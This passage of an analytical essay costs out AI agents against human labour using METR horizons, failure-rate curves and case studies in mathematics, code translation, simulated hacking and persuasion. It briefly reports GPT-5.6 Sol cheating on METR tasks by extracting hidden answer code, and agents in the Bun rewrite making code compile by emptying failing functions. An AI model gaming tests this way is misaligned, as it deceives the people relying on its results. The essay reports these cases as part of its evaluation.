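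Even with cost data, the hourly cost of some newer models would be very uncertain, because METR can no longer measure their horizons well. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If a task at the horizon cost $500, the hourly cost could be $44, $7 or less than $2. METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust.

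The closest thing to a test with 2026 models is METR's experiment with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. In July, METR (2026) measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. People had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI judge that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

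METR then let six models work on the same problem, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, achieved nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300, and each was a better buy than people only on budgets below its horizon. The two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had horizons of $2,300 and $3,300.

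Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, an improvement that would take a person about 24 hours. If the run used its full $10,000, it cost roughly $420 per hour of human work, nearly three times the wage. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once they have found those, spending more or starting a second run achieves little, while people keep finding others.

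This fits Ord's view that agents become uneconomical at the edge of their abilities. But the range in which agents are more cost-effective than people grew from nothing to a few thousand dollars between the 2025 models and the newest ones, as Greenblatt would predict. Neither finding settles whether hourly costs rise with task length, since METR tested only one problem.

Inference was also a small part of the cost of most runs. Experiments made up 70% to 90%, because the agents had constant access to 32 chips and probably used them wastefully. Inference alone would cost $40 to $125 per human hour for Opus 4.8, which is less than the wage. METR left computing costs out of the human estimate because the contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records. Cheaper tokens would do little to reduce the cost of this kind of research, but METR expects a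 more efficient harness to reduce it.

The agents look worse when the quality of their work is considered. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting.

The largest uncertainty is what the human work costs. METR recalculated the expenditure horizons with a lower and a higher figure:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
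|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human labor costs 40% of what METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27. But METR thinks it is more likely to have underestimated the human effort than overestimated it, because its figure leaves out the earlier research that contributors drew on and much of the time they spent thinking about and discussing ideas.

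## Does unreliability make long tasks unaffordable?

An APS system has to carry out long plans, and each step is a chance to fail. The hourly costs in Ord's essay are for single attempts, so the cost of a finished task also depends on how many attempts it takes. A task at a model's 50% time horizon takes two attempts on average. A task well beyond that horizon could take a handful or billions, depending on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

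Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest rule: an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a skilled person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% time horizon *h* becomes the agent's half-life. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

If a long task is a chain of short ones and an agent can't recover from failing any of them, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord plotted the resulting curve against METR's results for several models and found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. He called this suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

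If an attempt costs *k* per hour of human work, dividing its cost by the chance of success gives an expected cost per solved task of

*kt* × 2^(*t*/*h*).

A person paid *w* an hour costs *wt*. The two are equal when

*t* = *h* × log₂(*w*/*k*).

Suppose *h* is 4 hours, the agent costs $10 per hour of work, and a person costs $120 per hour. A 4-hour task takes the agent two attempts on average and costs $80, against $480 for the person. A 16-hour task takes an average of 16 attempts at $160 each, or $2,560, against $1,920 for the person. The two costs are equal at about 14 hours, and beyond that the agent's cost rises steeply. A 40-hour task takes an average of 1,024 attempts and costs $409,600, against $4,800 for the person.

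Cheaper tokens don't help much, because the crossing point depends on the logarithm of the price. Cutting the agent's hourly cost tenfold moves the crossing point to just under 28 hours, while only doubling the horizon moves it to just under 29.

The formula makes agents look too expensive compared with people, for two reasons. First, it counts the full price of every failed attempt. An agent that noticed each fatal mistake immediately and started again would finish the 16-hour task for about $870 on average, and the crossing would be at 22 hours, though real agents often spend more on the problems they fail. Second, the formula assumes that people always succeed, but in METR's tests they succeeded only a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. If a person also needed five attempts, the crossing would be at about 24 hours, though a firm's own staff would probably need fewer.

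### Checking the work in steps

Suppose the 16-hour task divides into four 4-hour steps, and someone checks each step before the agent starts the next. Each step costs $80, so the computation costs $320 instead of $2,560. The saving comes entirely from the checks, which let the agent repeat one step instead of the whole task. Without them, the agent would have to get all four steps right in a row, with a 50% chance on each, and its chance of completing the task would still be 1 in 16.

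The cost of a task also includes checking every attempt, even the failed ones. If a reviewer at $120 an hour needs a fifth of the time a person would have taken to do each step, each check costs $96. The four steps need eight attempts on average, so checking costs $768, more than twice as much as the computation. The total is $1,088, which is still much less than the $1,920 it would cost to have a person do the work. At these prices, human checking costs more than computation whenever it takes more than five minutes for each hour a person would have spent on the work.

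The cost of checking matters even more if the task can't be divided. At the same rate of review, the task length at which using AI becomes more expensive than using a person falls from 14 hours to about 7. Making the computation free would raise it only to 9 hours, because beyond that the reviewer's time alone costs more than having a person do the task.

Automatic checks, where they work, are far cheaper than human review. Software often comes with tests, and one AI model can review another's output. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, one AI critic and one round of review gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt, including the agent's own costs. Four critics gave 65.8% at $0.62. About $0.14 of that went to the critics, which would pay for four seconds of the human reviewer's time. But the gains were modest and uneven. A second round of review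 raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

An imperfect check is also much less useful on a long task than on a short one. Suppose a reviewer accepts all good work and 10% of failed work. On 4-hour steps, where half the attempts succeed, 91% of the accepted work is good. On the undivided 16-hour task, where only 1 attempt in 16 succeeds, 40% of the accepted work is good. A buyer relying on this reviewer for the undivided task would pay for fewer attempts than the formula predicts, but would usually get a bad result.

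Some failures do damage that a check can't undo. If each failed attempt at the 16-hour task caused $100 of damage, the 15 expected failures would add $1,500 to the cost. Several of the abilities in Carlsmith's premise are for tasks that carry this risk. A failed intrusion may alert the target, and a failed negotiation can't always be restarted, so there may be only one attempt, however cheap attempts are.

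### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's data fall off more gently than the half-life rule predicts. Under that rule, the longest task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. The curve for people is flatter still. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, and a constant failure rate would then predict 0.4% at 12 hours, far below the 20% observed. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.)

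Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of breaking changes with age. Written in terms of the horizon, the chance of success becomes

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*).

This is the half-life rule when *κ* = 1, but when *κ* is below 1, the failure rate appears to decline as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *κ* to be below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that his assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong. He puts *κ* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. If so, agents would do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones.

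*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum essay, treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, instead of modeling the task as a chain of subtasks. In the standard version of this model, the chance of success is *h*/(*h* + *t*), where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. This is the type of curve METR uses, with a particular slope. The expected number of attempts is then 1 + *t*/*h*, which grows linearly with task length.

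The three curves agree at the 50% horizon and give very different bills beyond it. These are the costs per solved task in the example, before any checking:

| Task length | Person | Half-life | Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $480 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 16 hours | $1,920 | $2,560 | $790 | $800 |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | $409,600 | $6,300 | $4,400 |
| 160 hours | $19,200 | $1.8 quadrillion | $910,000 | $65,600 |
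| Crossing point | | 14 hours | 34 hours | 44 hours |

On the half-life curve, a month's work would cost more than ten times the world's annual output, so it would fail even the loosest reading of the feasibility clause, which requires only one willing buyer. On the other two curves, a government or large company could pay for it. But if the work divided into forty 4-hour steps, the half-life model would give $3,200 for computation and $7,680 for human checking at the earlier rate, which together are less than the wage. Whether a long plan is affordable therefore depends at least as much on how well it divides into steps that somebody can check as on which curve is right.

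The data don't settle which curve to use. Ord reports that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data. He also reports that the two curves differ 20-fold in the length of task they predict an agent can do with 99% reliability.

### Do retries help?

A more serious problem is that the table's last two columns treat all tasks of the same length as equally hard. The Weibull curve gives the agent about a 20% chance on a 16-hour task, but an average of five attempts is enough only if every such task has that chance. The 20% may instead be an average, like a benchmark score, over tasks the agent nearly always solves and tasks it never solves.

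Ord had warned in a footnote to his first paper that mixing easy and hard tasks would make a constant failure rate look like a declining one. Agents last longer on the easy tasks, so the average survival curve flattens even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

Repeated runs suggest that a model's success rate at a given task length largely reflects a mixture of tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined sets of runs in which the same model tried the same METR task several times. They found that 83% of these sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and a task's length fixed its chance of success.

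Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, measured how retrying affects the cost per solution. He used records of one coding agent that had tried each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems four times, and assumed that the buyer stops at the first success. One attempt solved 59.7% of the problems, at $0.70 per solution. Allowing up to four attempts solved 70.0% and raised the cost per solution to $1.32. If every problem had been equally hard, four attempts would have solved 97%. Each extra solution cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth, because the remaining problems were increasingly hard. The agent got no feedback between attempts, so a harness that told it what went wrong might do better.

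An employer who can't rely on retries can still have the agent try each task once and give the failures to people. One attempt at a 16-hour task costs $160. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, paying a person to do the other 80% adds an average of $1,536 per task. The total of $1,696 is 12% less than paying a person to do every task. But if a person also had to check each attempt, and checking took a fifth of the working time, that would add $384, which is more than the saving.

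*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate really declines within a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at one task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long, even when some tasks are harder than others. If it declines, succeeding twice is less likely. Zhao found no clear evidence of a decline for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the failure rate rises. The newer data are mixed, and when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence for a rise disappeared.

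A failure rate that rises during a task would make long tasks very expensive. Suppose an agent completes the 4-hour version of a task half the time, and *κ* within the task is 2, which is close to Zhao's median estimate for the leading models in the newer data. The 16-hour version would then need 65,536 attempts and cost about $10 million. But Zhao's test depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, such as an equal mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. The result could also mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Distinguishing this from a rising failure rate would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

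So the gentler curves predict reasonably well how many long tasks an agent will complete on its first attempt, but they predict poorly the cost of completing a particular long task.

### What a longer horizon changes

On all three curves, success depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so if the hourly cost stays the same, the crossing point is a fixed multiple of the horizon. It is about 3.6 times *h* under the half-life rule, 8.4 times under the Weibull and 11 times under the difficulty rating.

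Some evidence suggests that newer models stretch the curve without changing its shape. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. Ord sees little change in *κ* over the years. METR's original method fits a separate slope to each AI system, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a statistical model with one slope for all systems predicted held-out results better on eleven of twelve measures.

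A year's work is about 2,000 hours. For an agent to do that work at the cost of a human's wage, without having its steps checked, its horizon would have to reach roughly 560 hours under the half-life rule or 180 under the difficulty rating. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours. If horizons kept doubling every seven months from there, they would reach 180 hours in 2.4 years and 560 in 3.3, so the choice between the mildest and harshest curves in the table would shift the date by less than a year. If each doubling took two years instead, horizons would reach those lengths in about 8 and 11 years, still well before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070.

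Ord found signs that the hourly cost rises as the horizon grows, so it may not stay at $10. But in the half-life example, doubling the horizon still moves the crossing to longer tasks unless the hourly cost also rises more than 3.5-fold.

A larger doubt is whether the curve holds at these lengths. METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, so a 2,000-hour plan is more than 60 times as long as anything in the data. Even within that range, Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems, and they see no reason to expect tasks longer than those in the suite to follow the present pattern.

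## What does it cost to have AI do the work the premise names?

Benchmark questions are poor stand-ins for the research, engineering, hacking and persuasion that Carlsmith has in mind. An ARC-AGI puzzle has a stated goal and an answer that a program can check, and nobody tries to stop the solver. In research or politics, somebody also has to choose the problem, get access to the people or machines involved, and judge the work. A model that solves puzzles for 52 cents each could still be expensive, or useless, for that work.

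The definition of an APS system also requires it to outperform the best humans, and most benchmark scores don't show whether a model does. Some costs are public for research, engineering and hacking, and there is enough detail about persuasion to estimate its cost. There don't seem to be comparable figures for Carlsmith's other examples, which are business, military and political strategy.

### Open problems in mathematics

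The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems of uneven difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Epoch AI made these conjectures into a benchmark. A model gets one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

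Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. The other four models solved nothing. If each of Astra's 66 other attempts cost $300, its attempts cost $20,265 in total, or about $10,100 per solution.

The actual spending was higher. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, which was over the limit and didn't count towards its score. Epoch AI then made more attempts, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total at over $220,000 for five solved problems. The cost per solution therefore depends on which spending is included:

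| Spending included | Total | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cheapest successful attempt at each problem | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |
| Benchmark run, with the $300 limit enforced | $20,265 | 2 | $10,100 |
| Benchmark run, as actually paid for | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

Astra's 14 successful attempts, including repeat solutions of the same problem, cost about $4,600. The other 98% of the money went to failed attempts. Retrying helped little, as in the earlier software tests. Astra succeeded on all ten of its attempts at two of the problems, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed.

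An announcement that mentions only successes can therefore make research look more than a hundred times cheaper than it was. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. According to the statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. That is $200 per problem, but the figure wouldn't include money spent on problems that Astra failed to solve. It also leaves out the work of the people who turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help.

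None of these figures can be compared with a human price, because no human had solved the problems. The conjecture that Astra disproved for $405, for example, dates from 1931. Universities pay mathematicians a salary whether or not they solve anything, and nobody has recorded how many hours they spent on failed attempts. Erdős offered cash prizes for some of his problems, but only the solver receives the money, so the prizes don't show what everyone's attempts cost.

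As a rough comparison, $44,000 buys about nine weeks of work at the $120 an hour that Ord uses for an engineer. People would be cheaper only if a mathematician could solve one of these problems every nine weeks on average, which seems very unlikely given how long most of them have gone unsolved.

Astra outperformed the best humans on the five problems it solved, and nobody guided it during the attempts. But Bloom chose the problems, and people or other AI systems had already written them in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics, and the benchmark doesn't test that. Lean confirms that the proofs are correct, but mathematicians still have to work out what is new in them, and the bill doesn't include their time.

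The mathematics alone may cost less than these figures suggest, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary language, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code.

More solutions followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, and the page gives no cost for them.

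### Research without an automatic check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such research, using the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One was about language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for inference and a separate GPU budget to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

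They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had concluded that no method could work after a few had failed. Both still found some minor results interesting. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of hours of computing on rented chips.

The agents spent a little over a third of the inference budget on one paper and about 40% on the other, or roughly $1,000 to $1,200 each. A bigger budget or cheaper tokens would therefore probably not have helped. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, and that agent failed in similar ways.

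No papers were accepted, so we can't calculate a cost per accepted paper. Two failures don't show that the agents can never succeed, since a system that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, these agents clearly didn't match the original authors, let alone outperform the best researchers.

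The inference bill also leaves out a good deal of human work. The authors formulated the questions and helped set the budgets. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Expert review takes days, and two eight-hour days at $120 an hour cost $1,920, more than the inference for either paper. If one paper in ten were good enough, each good paper would cost about $11,000 in inference and another $19,200 in review.

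Other AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. In 2025, one of three papers that the system AI Scientist-v2 wrote scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. But as Kirgis and colleagues note, a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the acceptances, which hides the cost of failures as the $317 figure does for Erdős problems.

### Rewriting a large program

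Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

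His token counts support that figure. The agents used 5.9 billion tokens of new input at $10 per million ($59,000), 72 billion tokens of input read from the cache at $1 per million ($72,000) and 690 million tokens of output at $50 per million ($34,500), for a total of $165,500. The largest expense was rereading the record of earlier work from the cache, even though cached input was a tenth of the price of new input.

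Sumner estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year to do the same job. At $250,000 per engineer, that is $750,000, or 4.5 times the AI bill. Spread over the 6,000 hours the engineers would have worked, the AI bill comes to $27.50 an hour, compared with $125 for the engineers. The engineers would be cheaper only if Sumner's estimate were more than four times too high. His estimate assumes engineers who already knew the code well, unlike the contractors METR timed.

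However, Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, so he may have reason to present it favourably. Willison notes that Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens, so the $165,000 is an estimate of what an outside customer would have paid. Nobody appears to have checked the human estimate independently.

The bill also excludes Sumner's time. He spent three hours planning the translation with Claude and most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. At one point the agents got the program to compile by replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones. Eleven eight-hour days of his time at $125 an hour would add $11,000. The $165,000 also excludes work done after he merged the new code into the main version, including 11 rounds of AI security review and fixes for 19 known faults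 that the translation had introduced.

People also supplied the automatic check, a test suite Bun already had that makes more than a million comparisons between expected and actual behaviour. The agents worked until the new version passed the whole suite. The old program also specified almost everything the new one had to do. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such specification, which probably explains much of why their two $1,000 projects failed and the $165,000 Bun project succeeded.

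No human team could plausibly have rewritten Bun in 11 days, so the agents outperformed people on speed. It is less clear that they wrote better code, because they were meant to copy the existing design closely. An expert engineer also directed them throughout, so they fell short of the near-full automation that Carlsmith's definition requires.

The Bun project also shows that the cost of human labour can be the wrong comparison. Sumner writes that the team would never have spent three engineer-years on the translation, because all other work would have stopped. The realistic alternative was to keep the old code and fix its faults one by one. The translation became worth doing because AI could do it in 11 days for $165,000.

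### Attacking a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on a simulated company network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each.

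AISI's published results for Mythos give token budgets but don't seem to include a dollar figure, though one can be estimated from an earlier model. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI's accompanying paper as putting the best 100-million-token run by Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 22 of the 32 steps, at about $80. Bowley says Mythos costs five times as much per token, so a full attempt would cost about $400 if it used tokens in similar proportions. With a 30% success rate, each takeover would cost about $1,300, compared with $2,400 for 20 hours of human work at $120 an hour. Bowley puts the human time at 14 hours, which would cost $1,680. Given how rough these figures are, the model and the expert cost about the same.

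AISI found that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget might raise the success rate. Doubling the budget to $800 would lower the cost per takeover if the success rate rose above 60%, and increase it if the rate stayed below 60%.

Hacking benchmarks usually consist of separate, self-contained challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a 73% success rate for Mythos on expert-level challenges of this kind, compared with 30% on the whole network. The network also takes more computation. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the separate tasks it uses to measure time horizons, one-fortieth of the network's budget.

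The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no active defenders or defensive software, so the $1,300 doesn't include the cost of avoiding detection or starting again after being caught. It also doesn't include the cost of choosing a target, since AISI built the network and set the goal. AISI's results don't show that Mythos outperforms the best human hackers, because the 20 hours is an estimate of how long experts would need, and the model failed most of its attempts.

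Whether an attack is affordable also depends on what the defender spends. Willison quotes Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding more weaknesses as it uses more tokens, a system's owner has to spend more on looking for them than attackers do. A $1,300 takeover could become much more expensive after the owner uses the same model to find and fix the easiest ways in.

### Persuading people in conversation

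The clearest evidence of AI outperforming the best humans comes from persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' opinions on British political issues through text chats. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the fundraisers. In the first two studies, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

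The paper's main text gives pay rates for every group of people but no running cost for the AI, though the length of the chats allows an estimate. A typical conversation had six turns, and the AI wrote an average of 294 words per turn, or about 2,400 output tokens in total. If the instructions took 1,000 tokens and the harness re-sent the whole chat at each turn, the input would be about 12,500 tokens. At Astra's list prices, the conversation would cost about 25 cents. The systems replied in under a second, so they can't have done much hidden reasoning.

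A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. At £140 an hour, a fundraiser's time for one chat cost about £33. A debater's time cost £7, plus an average bonus of £8.50 and about eight hours of paid preparation. Even if a pound were worth only a dollar, the debater would cost about 60 times as much as the AI, and the fundraiser about 130 times as much. The AI would still be cheaper than either if it cost ten times the estimate.

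The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Longer messages cost only a few cents more.

In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person on average and the AI 21.3 pence. Ten minutes of a fundraiser's time cost £23, so the fundraisers lost a great deal of money. The AI may have come close to covering its running cost. (The £1 limit makes both look worse than they would in a real campaign.)

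The effects mostly faded. A median of ten months after the political chats, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Cheap conversations could be repeated, but the experiments don't show whether repetition would make the effects last.

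The largest expense left out of the 25-cent estimate is getting people to take part. Participants received about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute chat, which is more than ten times the estimated cost of the AI. A real campaign would have to pay people too, or find people willing to talk for that long without payment. It would also have to get past messaging services' checks for fake accounts.

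The researchers also gave the AI a persuasive strategy that had worked well in earlier studies, and they assigned the position it argued for in each chat. The AI never had to decide whom to persuade or of what. The 25 cents therefore pays for more effective persuasion than the best debaters managed in a text chat, but not for the planning that would turn many such chats into political power.

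## Can such systems be paid for and run in large numbers?

A 25-cent conversation uses a model someone has already trained and chips someone has already bought. An APS system's financial feasibility may therefore also depend on whether anyone can afford to train it, and whether there are enough chips and money to run many copies.

### Training as a budget question

Cotra's 2020 model, one of the data points Carlsmith cites alongside his 65%, treats affordability as a question about training. It estimates how much computation would be needed to train a transformative model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It compares this requirement with what the biggest spender could buy in a given year:

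affordable computation = willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar.

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year that someone can pay for enough computation to train it. If training needs 10³⁰ FLOP and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, the training run costs $1 trillion, which is probably too much for anyone. If better algorithms then halve the requirement and a dollar buys twice as much computation, the cost drops to $250 billion. Cotra was very unsure how much computation training would need, so she spread her estimate over many orders of magnitude, and the model gives a probability for each year.

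Her central assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. That makes about $6 billion in 2030 and $180 billion in 2040. One percent of US GDP is now roughly $300 billion. The model has no separate test of whether customers could afford to run the resulting system.

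### What developers spend now

The computation in the final training run still seems to cost less than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also lists a data centre in New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, with the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a capital cost of $35 billion. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives an H100's speed as 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumes that developers get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the data centre could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three weeks. If the data centre lasts five years and costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, those three weeks would cost about $450 million.

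That is less than half of Cotra's figure for 2025, though developers may have kept larger runs secret. It also leaves out interest, staff and the experiments before the final run.

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, spending on the largest run has to grow almost fourfold a year to keep up. That spending would rise from $450 million to $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in about five years. After that, training computation could grow only about as fast as hardware improves and the economy expands, unless somebody was willing to spend a larger share of GDP on one model. Even with a fixed budget, a 30% yearly improvement would multiply the computation it buys by about 36,000 between 2030 and 2070, though nobody knows whether hardware can keep improving for that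 long.

An AI company's total spending is far higher than the cost of one run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

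Anthropic uses most of its computing to develop models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, less than a third of it on serving customers. The rest includes experiments and failed attempts as well as training finished models. A company with this budget could put several billion dollars into a single run if it expected a large enough gain.

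### Borrowing against future revenue

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Few companies can pay that from their own funds. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test of whether companies can borrow the money instead. In November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced $50 billion of new infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

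About $34.5 billion of the debt is for Google's AI chips (TPUs). A company set up only for this deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom covers most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion is for building five data centres, where Google guarantees part of the rent.

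Lenders supplied $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points overstates the value of the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year, which is small for a company whose revenue had passed $47 billion a year by May 2026. But we can't tell whether anyone would have lent the full amount without Broadcom.

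Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth. That seems right for the next few years, although the evidence comes from one company during a boom, and the guarantors profit when more chips are sold. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion.

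The biggest technology companies are also running out of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts spending by the largest cloud companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027.

Costs on this scale keep the number of frontier developers small. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports annual revenues of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, but only about $1 billion for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek still produces capable models, so a smaller developer may be able to follow the leaders at much lower cost. On Carlsmith's argument, more developers would make premise 4 more likely.

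### How many copies could run?

A developer that can train a model already has enough chips to run many copies of it. *Counting AGIs*, a forum essay, quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at ten words a second each.

Such numbers can be roughly derived from the compute used in training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token, and generating a token takes about two per parameter. A cluster that trains a model on *D* tokens in time *T* can therefore generate about 3*D*/*T* tokens per unit of time. With 10 trillion tokens and 100 days, that is about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for 350,000 copies producing ten tokens a second each.

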